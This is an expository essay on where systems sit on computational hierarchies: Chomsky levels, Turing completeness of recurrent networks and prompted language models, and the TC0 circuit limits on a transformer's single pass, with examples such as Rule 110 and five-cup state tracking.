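The distinction is still useful because it predicts what happens when memory changes. An unchanged sorting program can sort longer lists when its computer has more memory. A pushdown machine with room for nests three deep needs only a little more room to handle four, whereas the equivalent table for three types of pair needs 108 new states. A researcher can therefore test a claim about competence by giving a person pencil and paper. If the person can then apply the same rule at greater depth, that supports separating the rule from the memory, even though the person with the paper is still a finite system.

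Fitch and Friederici also repeat an argument by the psycholinguist Willem Levelt that a child could not learn a finite-state model of English. In a sentence beginning "The woman you recently invited", 15 words may separate "woman" from "seems", the verb that has to agree with it. A model that predicts each word from the previous 15 would have at least 4^15 parameters, or more than a billion. To learn them all in ten years, a child would have to learn more than three every second, day and night.

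This is a good argument against models that remember only a fixed number of recent words, but not against finite-state automata in general, because distance alone is no obstacle to them. The growth of k^D with nested pairs is a stronger argument, although people rarely nest deeply enough for k^D to become enormous.

Some researchers doubt that unboundedness should be the test. Palazzolo, in *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*, proposes that human syntax developed from simpler hierarchies of limited depth, which other living animals may have. Nesting to a fixed depth is regular, so an animal that groups calls into units within larger units could still be at the lowest Chomsky level. To find such grouping, a researcher would need evidence of strong generative capacity.

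### New lengths, errors and internal evidence

Testing a subject on strings longer than those in its training rules out some lookup tables. Suppose an animal learns A^n B^n with n up to three and then correctly handles n equal to five. It can't have memorised the answer from training. But an automaton with 12 states still fits the enlarged record, so the test rules out one explanation of how the animal learned, but not the lowest class. Morgan similarly explained his dog's trick with the latch by looking at how the dog had learned it.

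De Santo and Rawski favour testing subjects on new strings because the patterns to which a subject generalises depend on its memory and other resources. Researchers also test trained networks this way. The tests are informative only if the new strings can show whether the subject or network is using a simpler rule. For example, strings with unequal numbers of A's and B's can show whether it ignores the counts.

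Errors are better evidence of how a system stores items than of which class it belongs to, as when the adults' timing suggested a queue instead of a stack. Fitch and Friederici point out that a pushdown automaton with a shallow stack copes with long distances but fails at several levels of nesting, as people do. Gaps in a memorised table should produce a different pattern. A person with such gaps would repeatedly fail on particular combinations of shapes and succeed on others of the same depth, while a person who ran out of memory would have trouble with every combination of that depth. But an engineer could build a finite-state automaton that imitates either pattern, so errors cannot prove that a system belongs to a higher class.

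Internal evidence can distinguish systems that behave identically. The 2020 paper on bounded brackets describes one recurrent network with a separate hidden unit for each state of the automaton, and another that stores the open brackets much more compactly. Both generate the same language, but inspection would show something close to a table in the first and a reusable memory in the second. A researcher can test for a reusable memory by changing the network's record of the innermost open bracket. This should change which closing bracket comes next, whatever brackets lie outside it. If the network passes this test for many combinations of brackets, a stack is a good description of how it works, although its finite memory still places it at the regular level.

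### Block's lookup-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that uses a lookup table to hold typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. When a judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. It could pass for an intelligent person, yet Block concluded that it had no intelligence of its own and only repeated the work of its programmers. He argued from this that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

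Nobody could build this machine. If the judge had two sensible choices at each of 300 points, the list would need about 10^90 conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, because he was arguing against the view that the right behaviour is by definition enough for intelligence. But because a complete table would be so large, success in a long and varied conversation is strong evidence that a real system does not work from one.

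Block judged the machine unintelligent because of how it arrives at its replies, not because of its size or its Chomsky level. A computer with a compact program might give the same replies for an hour by working each one out. Its replies would form the same finite language, and because its memory is fixed, it would also be a finite-state automaton. The Chomsky hierarchy does not rank machines by how they arrive at their replies, so it cannot capture Block's distinction between the two.

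## Turing completeness in recurrent networks and prompted language models

Any finite record of behaviour is consistent with a system in the lowest Chomsky class. Many theorists instead ask whether a neural network could in principle reach the highest class, which corresponds to the Turing machine on the scale of automata that Fitch and Friederici recommend. If the Church–Turing thesis is true, no mechanical procedure can compute anything a Turing machine cannot, so this level looks like a natural maximum for minds too.

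Turing also showed that a universal Turing machine can read a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitate it step by step. If some program can reason, a universal machine can run that program. A universal machine therefore seems capable of every computable mental faculty.

### Newell and Simon's hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, built a theory of intelligence on this idea in their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds structures made of symbols and can create, copy, change and destroy them. A symbol can stand for a thing in the world or for a process the machine can carry out, so the machine can store instructions and follow them later. Newell and Simon pointed out that any such system is a universal machine.

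Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis holds that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. This means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and that any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised to show general intelligence. They offered this as an empirical claim, comparable to the cell doctrine in biology. Their evidence was that symbol-processing programs could solve problems and that the steps of some programs resembled those people reported when they thought aloud.

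Under the hypothesis, a universal machine must also be large enough and suitably organised to be intelligent. Newell and Simon added that symbol systems solve problems by searching through possible solutions, and that intelligence lies in keeping the search from growing exponentially. The claim of necessity is open to dispute, since Granger, for example, places the human mind well below the Turing machine.

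### How little universality takes

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update at the same time. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour holds a 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours hold 1s. Otherwise it becomes 0. A row with a single 1 turns into 11, then 111, then 1101, then 11111.

Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that this rule is universal. His proof uses tag systems, a model of computation devised by the logician Emil Post. A tag system holds a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first symbol, appends the string its rules assign to that symbol, and deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front, so the string acts as a queue. John Cocke and Marvin Minsky showed in 1964 that tag systems that delete two symbols at a time can simulate any Turing machine.

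In Rule 110, some small patterns travel across a repeating background at steady speeds and change when they collide. Cook arranged these patterns so that some represent a tag system's string and others its rules, and their collisions delete and add symbols in the string. His construction needs a starting row with patterns that repeat forever in both directions, but Rule 110 itself has only eight cases.

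### A stack in the digits of one number

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that a recurrent network with a fixed number of neurons can simulate any Turing machine. Their network simulates a machine with two stacks, which can replace a Turing machine's tape because one stack can hold everything to the left of the current cell and the other everything to the right.

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, outline how the network stores a whole stack of 0s and 1s in the activation, or output value, of a single neuron. The activation is a fraction written in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1, starting from the top of the stack. The stack 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, or 55/64. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and cuts the result off at 0 and 1,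 which is enough to operate the stack. If *x* is the stored number:

- To read the top item, the network computes 4*x* − 2 and cuts it off. For 55/64, this gives about 1.44, which becomes 1.
- To remove the top item, it computes 4*x* − 3 if that item is 1, or 4*x* − 1 if it is 0. For 55/64, this gives 7/16, the code for 01.
- To add an item, it computes *x*/4 + 3/4 for a 1, or *x*/4 + 1/4 for a 0. Adding 0 to the original stack gives 119/256, the code for 0101.

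Because the encoding uses only the digits 1 and 3, the number lies between 1/4 and 1/2 when a 0 is on top and is at least 3/4 when a 1 is on top, which leaves a gap between the two cases. In ordinary binary, a stack that starts 0111 and one that starts 1000 could have codes arbitrarily close together, so no neuron with fixed weights could reliably tell them apart.

The number of neurons stays fixed, but the number of digits grows with the stack. Each item on the stack takes two more bits, so a standard 64-bit floating-point number, with 53 significant bits, can hold only about 26 items. Removing an item also multiplies any rounding error by four. Siegelmann and Sontag therefore assumed exact arithmetic with as many digits as the computation needs. With any fixed limit on digits, the network is a finite-state automaton.

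Siegelmann and Sontag also proved that if the weights can be arbitrary real numbers, a network can recognise every formal language, including those that no Turing machine can recognise, because the infinitely many digits of one weight can store all the answers. In both proofs, they specified the weights themselves instead of training the network. Fitch and Friederici note that it has often been difficult or impossible to get recurrent networks to do what they could do in theory.

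### Transformers built by hand

Pérez and colleagues proved a similar result for transformers. For any Turing machine, they construct a transformer that uses its list of past outputs in place of the tape. It produces one output for each step of the machine, recording the machine's state and the symbol being read. The first layer works out the machine's next move. The second uses attention, which combines information from different positions, to add up the moves so far and find which cell the machine has reached. The third finds the last time the machine visited that cell and copies the symbol it wrote there.

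The construction needs unlimited precision to number the positions, and Pérez and colleagues showed that their transformer is no longer Turing complete if its precision is fixed. The construction also uses hard attention, which puts weight only on the highest-scoring positions, whereas real models use softmax attention, which puts some weight on all of them.

Their proof uses a different transformer for each Turing machine. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a single transformer for all of them and puts the program in the prompt. The program is a list of instructions for moving along two tapes, writing on them and jumping to other instructions. The transformer records each step of the program in its chain of thought, using an alphabet of 23 tokens. Precision still has to grow, but only as the logarithm of the input length plus the running time. The context window,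 which is the text the model can read at once, has no limit. Qiu and colleagues built this transformer by hand and left open whether training could produce one like it.

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps the precision fixed as well. The context window works as a queue, with the oldest token at the front and the newest at the back. The transformer's size in bits stays the same however long the input is, but the window must grow in proportion to the memory the simulated machine uses.

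### Language models as universal machines

Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a language model with a limited context window is a finite-state automaton. He connected one such model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory that it could read and write. Without changing the model's weights, he used prompts to make the combined system simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols.

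In that system, ordinary software did some of the work by parsing the model's output. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed this software and relied on autoregressive decoding, in which a model adds its output to the text and then continues from the longer text. The context window starts at the front of a long string and moves forward one symbol at a time, while the model adds its output to the end. This makes the model a Lag system, a relative of Post's tag systems that reads the first few symbols to choose what to append and then deletes only the first.

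Schuurmans and colleagues translated the same universal machine into a Lag system with 2,027 rules, each matching two symbols. They found a single prompt that made Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly. Universality depends on the few rules that append two symbols instead of one. Each step removes one symbol, so without those rules the string could never grow, and the system would be only as powerful as a linear-bounded automaton.

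In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and found a prompt that made a Llama 4 model follow them all. They then did the same with untrained networks with random weights. An untrained network cannot follow English instructions, so they trained a separate codebook that represents each of the Lag system's 249 symbols in a form that makes the network respond correctly. The network's weights never changed. Transformers and recurrent networks both followed every rule above a minimum size, which depended on the design.

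| Result | Held fixed | May grow | Part played by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag | Neurons and weights | Digits in each activation | None |
| Pérez and colleagues | Layers and weights, for a given Turing machine | Precision and number of past outputs | None |
| Schuurmans | Model and its window | External memory | Ordinary training only |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | Model, window and prompt | String outside the window | Ordinary training only |
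| Qiu and colleagues | One transformer for all programs | Precision and window | None |
| *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* | Precision and size of the transformer | Window | None |
| Lewandowski and colleagues | Model and its window | String outside the window | Ordinary training for Llama 4; only the codebook for random networks |

### One model at several levels

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that many of these proofs describe a family of transformers rather than a single model, because the context window or the precision has to grow with the input. Circuit theory similarly uses a different circuit for each input length. A deployed model has a fixed window and fixed precision, and separate software decides which text to put in the window when the full text no longer fits.

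Cui and colleagues show that changing the software around a language model can move the system from the bottom of the Chomsky hierarchy to the top, even when the model stays the same. If the software replaces older text with a summary whenever the context window fills up, the system can recognise only regular languages. If it keeps the whole string and moves the window along it, appending one token at a time, the system can do whatever a Turing machine can do with memory proportional to the input, which corresponds to a deterministic form of the context-sensitive level. Letting the model append two tokens at a time, or read and write an outside memory, can make the system Turing complete.

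Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex use summaries of this kind, but they can also save files and run programs, so the lowest level does not describe the whole product. Cui and colleagues add that any system able to run Python programs is Turing complete, whatever model it contains.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, reach a similar conclusion for models with chain of thought. They prove that no single transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length. Unlimited precision does not fully solve the problem. In the softmax transformers they study, the effect of changing one early token on the final scores shrinks towards zero as the input grows, so the model cannot keep choosing the right next token by any fixed margin. A fixed-precision transformer can simulate any Turing machine if it is given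 a memory and simple tools.

### Why universality is a poor mark of sophistication

Rule 110, an untrained network with a suitable codebook, and a person with pencil and paper are all computationally universal, so a scale with universality at the top would rank them equally. Knowing that a language model is also universal therefore cannot help an observer decide whether a proof it produced came from reasoning.

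The experiments with language models tested less than the word "universal" suggests. Lewandowski and colleagues checked 1,857 cases of a finite table, and the unlimited memory was in the string outside the model. Cui and colleagues prove that a transformer with a window of two tokens can implement any table that assigns one symbol to each pair of symbols. Following more than a thousand arbitrary rules from a prompt without a mistake is evidence that a trained model can follow instructions precisely, an ability the Chomsky hierarchy does not measure.

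No physical system has unlimited memory, but it still makes sense to ask what a system could do with more. The results of Cui and colleagues show that for a language model, the answer also depends on how the surrounding software uses the extra memory.

Universality also does not determine how long a computation takes or which programs a system runs. A universal machine may run a program that only prints zeros. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that because language models are universal, their failures at planning or mathematics are failures to find the right prompt rather than inherent computational limits. In principle, a prompt exists for any computable behaviour, but it may be too long to find, or the computation may be too slow to finish. The same argument applies to an untrained network, so universality cannot explain why trained models plan better than untrained ones.

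### Whether ease of programming matters

Lewandowski and colleagues propose that training improves "programmability", meaning how easily someone can find a prompt that produces a desired behaviour. Programmability distinguishes between systems that universality groups together. A person can ask a trained model in English to sort a list, but an untrained network needs a specially trained codebook to do the same, and Rule 110 needs Cook's streams of colliding patterns.

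How easy a system is to program depends on who is programming it. An English speaker can easily use a language model by writing in English, but a programmer may find Python easier for an exact calculation. A system can also be easy to program without being sophisticated. A spreadsheet, for example, does what its user specifies, and the user supplies most of the intelligence.

Control seems more relevant when a system exercises it over itself. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length search for better prompts on their own, instead of leaving that work to the user. Barron and colleagues give humans as their example of the reflective architecture, the only one in their scheme that can represent and change its own control flow. A system that chooses a good method for an unfamiliar problem has something closer to a higher faculty than one that only follows a method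 it is given. However, a universal system could find a method by trying every possible program in turn, running each for longer and longer, and would eventually succeed if some program produced a correct answer that the system could check. An intelligent system would find a method faster, so a scale of self-control would have to take time into account.

### From what is computable to what is affordable

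In a 2011 essay, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson argued that philosophers miss a great deal when they ask only whether a problem is computable. Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Aaronson applies this to the claim that a waterfall can compute anything if someone interprets the motion of its water in the right way. If a person uses a waterfall to choose chess moves, but encoding the position in the water's motion and decoding a move from it takes as much computation as choosing the move without the waterfall, then the waterfall has contributed nothing to the computation.

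The untrained networks do better than the waterfall on this test. Their codebook only translates symbols one at a time, so it does not solve the whole problem in advance. The network applies the rules, although a table of 1,857 entries could do the same.

In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), Iris van Rooij argued that people can have only those cognitive capacities that a system with realistic time and memory could exercise. Suppose a psychologist proposes that people decide what to believe by finding the set of beliefs that fit together best. With 100 beliefs to accept or reject, there are 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30, far too many for a brain to check one by one. The psychologist must then find a faster method or revise the claim about what people compute.

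Some researchers take "tractable" to mean solvable in polynomial time. Van Rooij considers this too strict, because a problem can be hard in general but easy in the cases people meet. She prefers fixed-parameter tractability, which allows the time to grow very fast with some feature of the problem as long as that feature stays small in practice. For example, if a method took 2^k × n steps for n beliefs, k of them in serious conflict, then 100 beliefs with ten in conflict would take about 100,000 steps.

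Like Morgan's canon, the tractable cognition thesis limits the explanations a psychologist may offer. It also has a justification that most readings of "lower" lack, since a brain cannot use a process that would take longer than the brain's lifetime. But it rules out only processes that need too much computation, and does not require a researcher to choose, from those that remain, the one that needs the least.

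Some trivial systems keep their place on the scale even when time is limited. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that Rule 110 can simulate a Turing machine with only a polynomial slowdown. Rule 110 can therefore solve any problem in polynomial time that a Turing machine can. Resource limits are more useful for ranking problems and the methods for solving them than for ranking universal systems.

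Transformer constructions that are all Turing complete can differ greatly in the resources they need. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) compare several ways for a transformer to simulate a Turing machine that runs for t steps. One needs exponentially many tokens in t, while several others need a number proportional to t. If the model regularly replaces its chain of thought with a summary of the machine's current memory, the context window it needs can stay proportional to the size of that memory instead of growing with the running time.

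Brösamle and Eckstein also trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Models that wrote summaries solved very hard puzzles reliably, while same-sized models that kept all their notes failed once the notes grew too long. Larger models handled longer notes, but increasing numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. This suggests that the models needed to be larger, whereas earlier theory suggested that they needed greater precision.

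## The circuit-depth limit on a transformer's single pass

The constructions that make a transformer Turing complete let it write output and read it back for as many steps as a computation needs. But the single pass that produces one token goes through the same number of layers for ten tokens of input as for ten thousand, so theorists compare it with constant-depth circuits. This comparison puts an upper limit on what a single pass can compute, and it reverses the Chomsky hierarchy's ranking of some tasks.

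### What happens in one pass

A transformer turns each input token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position. Each layer then updates all the vectors in parallel, in two stages.

The first stage, attention, mixes information between positions. For each position, the layer computes a query, a key and a value from the current vector. It scores each pair of positions by taking the dot product of one's query and the other's key, and softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then adds the weighted average of the values to the position's vector. Most language models mask their attention, so that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. In the second stage, the layer applies the same small function to each position's vector separately.

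After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the answer, which may be the next token or, in studies of formal languages, whether the string belongs to the language.

No position can use what another position computes in the same layer. A model with 32 layers therefore has 32 rounds in which positions exchange information. If each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the calculation has to fit into those rounds, however long the input is.

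### Why a single pass stays within TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that such a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if its numbers have logarithmic precision. For an input of n tokens, each number then has at most c log n bits, for some constant c, so it can take only about n^c values, which is polynomial in n. That is enough bits to give every position its own label, but too few to pack a long input into one vector.

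Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the basic proof method as a simulation. A theorist builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer and then joins the circuits.

1. **Operations on a few numbers.** Scoring a pair of positions, or applying the small function in a layer's second stage, involves a fixed number of short numbers. A circuit can look up the result in a table. It has one AND gate for each possible input and, for each bit of the output, an OR gate that collects the inputs for which that bit is 1. Because the numbers are short, the table has polynomial size.
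2. **Sums over all positions.** Attention adds up n numbers, and a table of all their combinations would be exponentially large. Majority gates avoid this, because a designer can add constant inputs to turn one into a gate that tests whether at least k of its inputs are 1. A bit worth 1 feeds the gate through one wire, a bit worth 2 through two wires, a bit worth 4 through four, and so on. The number of wires carrying a 1 then equals the sum. To add 3, 1 and 2, the circuit tests all thresholds at once. The tests up to "at least 6" succeed and "at least 7" fails, so the sum is 6. The sum is at most polynomial in n, so polynomially many gates are enough.
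3. **Division.** To obtain an average, softmax attention divides a weighted sum by the total of the weights. With logarithmic precision both are short numbers, so another table gives the answer.
4. **Layers.** Each layer becomes a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size. Joining a fixed number of them gives another circuit of constant depth and polynomial size, which is what TC0 allows.

Earlier proofs placed similar transformers only in non-uniform TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a program with logarithmic memory can construct the circuits for every input length, so their result also shows limits on what transformers can compute compared with ordinary algorithms. For example, if TC0 differs from P, no transformer of this kind can solve every system of linear equations in one pass.

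Merrill and Sabharwal connect the limit to parallelism, the transformer's main practical advantage. Engineers can train transformers at a large scale because the computation runs in parallel, and a computation that finishes in a few parallel steps is by definition shallow. They speculate that any architecture equally suited to parallel hardware will face a similar limit. They also mention that the limit might help learning by narrowing what a network can represent, but they have no evidence for this.

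The theorem concerns exact answers on inputs of every length, so a particular transformer could still solve a hard problem on short inputs. It also covers only one pass, so it does not apply to a model that writes a chain of thought.

### Weaker attention and fixed precision

The proof uses majority gates only where attention adds numbers from many positions. If the model can't add accurately, the upper bound drops from TC0 to AC0.

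Hard attention removes the sum by copying only the value of the highest-scoring position, and finding that position requires comparisons but no counting. Fixing the number of bits also removes the sum, because a model that rounds cannot keep large counts accurate. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) uses a format with three significant bits, in which 9 rounds to 8. A model that adds 1s in this format stops at 8, so it gets the same total from eight tokens as from eight hundred.

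Real models have fixed precision, usually 16 or 32 bits, so logarithmic precision is a generous assumption for very long inputs. It is more reasonable at practical lengths, since 11 bits can label 2,048 positions.

Most of these results give only an upper bound, since transformers might be unable to compute much of what TC0 contains. One reason is that attention compares positions in pairs, so its work grows with the square of the input length, while a TC0 circuit may need work that grows with the cube or more. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) add polynomially many filler symbols after the input to give the model more room for parallel work. They prove that these transformers match AC0 exactly with constant precision and TC0 exactly with growing precision, provided that each vector has enough bits to distinguish the positions. Beyond that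 requirement, the width of the vectors and the choice between softmax and averaging hard attention don't affect the result.

Transformers that receive no information about position, apart from what a mask provides, have more restricted abilities.

| Transformer | Languages it can recognise in one pass |
|---|---|
| Softmax attention, logarithmic precision | Only languages in TC0; all of them with enough padding |
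| Softmax attention, fixed precision | Only languages in AC0; all of them with enough padding and width |
| Hard attention to a single position | Only languages in AC0, but not all of them |
| Masked hard attention to a single position, no position vectors | Exactly the star-free languages |

Andy Yang, David Chiang and Dana Angluin proved the result in the last row. A star-free language can be described using only letters, "or", "not" and "followed by", without any instruction to repeat something indefinitely. The tamarins' language (AB)^n is star-free, despite its repetition, because its strings are those that do not begin with B, end with A, or contain AA or BB. The language of all strings with an even number of A's is not star-free. All star-free languages are regular, so this transformer can recognise only part of the lowest Chomsky level.

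Ahvonen and colleagues found an even lower limit for transformers with a separate encoder for the input, fixed precision and no position vectors. These models recognise exactly the commutative star-free languages, in which membership depends only on how many times each token occurs, up to some maximum. They can check for exactly five A's, but they cannot check whether A's outnumber B's or distinguish AB from BA, so they cannot recognise (AB)^n. This limit does not apply to most practical models, because they encode position, but the result shows how much a transformer's place on the scale depends on details of its design.

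### Five cups and Barrington's theorem

Suppose five different cups stand in a row and someone repeatedly swaps two of them. After n swaps, an observer must say whether every cup is back where it started. This is an example of state tracking, which means keeping an exact record of a situation through a long series of updates.

Five cups have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible arrangements. An automaton with 120 states can track their order by changing state after each swap, so the sequences of swaps that restore the original order form a regular language. A recurrent network also reads one swap at a time and needs to store only the current arrangement.

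A system that processes all the swaps at once has more difficulty, because their order matters. Starting from 12345, swapping the first two places and then the second and third gives 23145, while doing so in the opposite order gives 31245. Counting how often each swap occurs is therefore not enough to determine the final arrangement.

A parallel system can still save time by combining neighbouring swaps. It first combines swaps 1 and 2 into one rearrangement, swaps 3 and 4 into another, and so on, then combines the results in pairs until one remains. Eight swaps take three rounds and 1,024 take ten. Each combination is a small task of fixed size, so a circuit of logarithmic depth can do the whole computation, which puts the problem in NC1.

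David Barrington proved in 1989 that the problem is also complete for NC1, so a simple translation can turn any problem in NC1 into a question about rearranging five cups. His proof represents "true" by a move that sends all five cups round a cycle, and "false" by leaving them alone. Suppose that move P cycles the cups if one condition holds, and move Q cycles them in a different way if another holds. Doing P, doing Q, undoing P and then undoing Q tests whether both conditions hold.

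- If the first condition fails, P and its reversal do nothing, so Q and its reversal cancel out.
- If the second condition fails, Q and its reversal do nothing, so P and its reversal cancel out.
- If both hold, the moves do not cancel, because their order matters. With suitable cycles, the result is another cycle of all five cups.

The four moves therefore act as an AND gate. A NOT gate needs only a small adjustment to the moves, and AND and NOT gates can replace any two-input gate. Each level of AND gates multiplies the number of moves by four, so a circuit with log₂ n levels needs at most n² moves, which is polynomial in n.

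With four cups, nesting this do-and-undo pattern three levels deep always returns every cup to its place, so Barrington's construction fails, and constant-depth circuits can track the cups. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states the general condition that the rearrangements must form a nonsolvable group, which requires at least five objects.

If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass. The same limit would apply to other tasks that are at least as hard as every problem in NC1. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether two points in a maze are connected.

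The scale may therefore have a boundary between four cups and five. This is a psychologically odd place for one, since a person would describe both games the same way and presumably follow them with the same abilities.

### Where the two orderings disagree

A^n B^n C^n is two Chomsky levels above the cup game but lies within AC0. A transformer can recognise it by counting. In one layer, each position checks whether its letter may follow the one before, which rules out strings like ABABCC. In the next, the final position gives equal weight to every position and averages the results. The string belongs to the language if its letters are in the right order and A, B and C each make up a third of it. The model needs logarithmic precision because, in a long string, one extra A changes these fractions only slightly.

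The counting method also works when the A's, B's and C's can come in any order, as long as there are equal numbers of each. This language is also above the context-free level, and recognizing it requires real counting. Comparing two counts is possible in TC0 but not in AC0, and *Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (2026) uses this fact to locate the exact difficulty of a puzzle.

TC0 circuits can also recognize correctly nested brackets of several kinds, like those in the experiments with crows and monkeys. For each position, the circuit counts how many brackets are still open. An opening bracket's partner is the first later bracket that returns the count to its value before the opening bracket. The circuit can find all the pairs at the same time and check that the kinds match.

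| Task | Chomsky level | Place among the circuit classes |
|---|---|---|
| (AB)^n | Regular | AC0 |
| Tracking two, three or four cups | Regular | TC0, but not AC0 |
| Tracking five cups | Regular | Complete for NC1 |
| Nested brackets of several kinds | Context-free | TC0, but not AC0 |
| A^n B^n C^n | Context-sensitive | AC0 |
| Equal numbers of A's, B's and C's in any order | Above context-free | TC0, but not AC0 |

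The orderings disagree because one measures memory and the other circuit depth. Tracking five cups takes only 120 states, while checking A^n B^n C^n takes memory that grows with the string. But checking A^n B^n C^n breaks down into independent comparisons, and nobody knows how to break down the cup game in the same way.

A researcher applying Morgan's canon could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the scale used. On the Chomsky scale, an explanation that credits a network with tracking five cups is lower than one that credits it with recognising A^n B^n C^n, but on the circuit scale it is higher. If a task counts as higher only when both scales agree, the two tasks are incomparable and the canon does not favour either explanation.

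### The case for circuits

Kolaitis and Sengupta prefer the circuit scale partly because a transformer, like a circuit, works in parallel instead of symbol by symbol. Its number of layers also corresponds to the circuit's depth, and its precision and type of attention determine which gates the circuit needs to simulate it. A theorist can change one of these features and see which class results, as Svete and colleagues did.

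These are good reasons to use circuits to study transformers, but weaker reasons to use them to compare transformers with brains or recurrent networks, which can keep updating the same state for as long as the input lasts. A constant-depth circuit resembles such a system no more closely than a pushdown automaton resembles a transformer. If researchers choose the best-fitting scale for each kind of system, they lose the common scale that Morgan's canon would need.

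The Chomsky hierarchy also remains informative about some transformers, since the star-free languages are a natural class within its lowest level. Kolaitis and Sengupta include this result in their survey and add that a central challenge is to connect all these theorems with the behaviour of trained models.

### Letting depth grow with the input

The ceiling depends on the number of layers staying fixed. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times, can recognise any regular language, including the cup game, if the number of repetitions grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. The weights are the same for every input length.

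The idea is the same as combining swaps in pairs. Each letter of a regular language changes an automaton's state in a fixed way, so the model can combine the effects of neighbouring letters, then of neighbouring pairs, until it has the effect of the whole string. The hard part is directing each position to the right partner in every round. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by showing that a few layers can divide small whole numbers and find the remainders.

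Merrill and Sabharwal also calculate that a transformer with a fixed depth of 32 layers can recognise any regular language on strings of up to 107 tokens, and that 80 layers are enough for about 440,000. Every four extra layers therefore double the length the model can handle. Making the vectors wider is far less efficient because, under the standard conjectures, a model of fixed depth would need a width that grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. When the researchers trained transformers on hard regular languages, the depth needed for successful training grew much as the theory predicts.

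With the right weights, an 80-layer transformer could therefore follow five cups through hundreds of thousands of swaps in a single pass. The TC0 theorem still applies, but at lengths few users would reach. A failure on 50 swaps would need some other explanation, such as what the model learned in training.

Depth is nevertheless a more useful measure here than a Chomsky level. Every finite record fits some finite-state automaton, so a researcher cannot use the Chomsky level alone to predict how a limited system will perform as inputs get longer. The log-depth theorem gives a sufficient number of layers for each input length. Svete and colleagues extend the scale upwards by showing that padded transformers with logarithmic looping and growing precision match threshold circuits of logarithmic depth, a class that contains NC1.

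### A ranking that rests on a conjecture

The claim that five cups are too many for a single pass depends on TC0 being smaller than NC1, which *Ceiling of a Task* names as its only unproved assumption. The question was still open in November 2026, when *Seeing vs. Counting* described TC0, logarithmic space and several larger classes as a chain in which every inclusion is "conjectured strict and none proved". NC1 lies between TC0 and logarithmic space, so a proof that TC0 is smaller than NC1 would also have shown that the first inclusion in that chain is strict.

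Proving such a separation means showing that some problem in NC1 has no constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size. Theorists are a long way from proving this. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), a current research goal is to prove that some explicit problem needs more than polynomial size even for threshold circuits of depth two.

A much smaller bound might be enough to separate TC0 from NC1. In the 1990s Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks proved that threshold circuits of depth d need at least about n^(1 + 1/c^d) wires to compute the parity of n bits, where c is about 2.41. For depth four this is roughly n^1.03, barely more than the length of the input. In 2019 Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed that if a bound of the same form held for an NC1-complete problem for every c greater than 1, the two classes would be different.

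AI systems proved several long-sought lower bounds in 2026, but not this one. The most prominent is for arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof does not provide a technique for separating traditional classes. Faisal reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026) a bound for ordinary Boolean circuits that test whether all the items in a list are different. This bound grows as the length of the list times a power of its logarithm, far below the superpolynomial bounds that usually separate classes.

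Experts disagree about how soon stronger results will come. Fortnow (2026), in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, does not expect to live to see a proof that P differs from NP. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, feels that such a proof "is not far".

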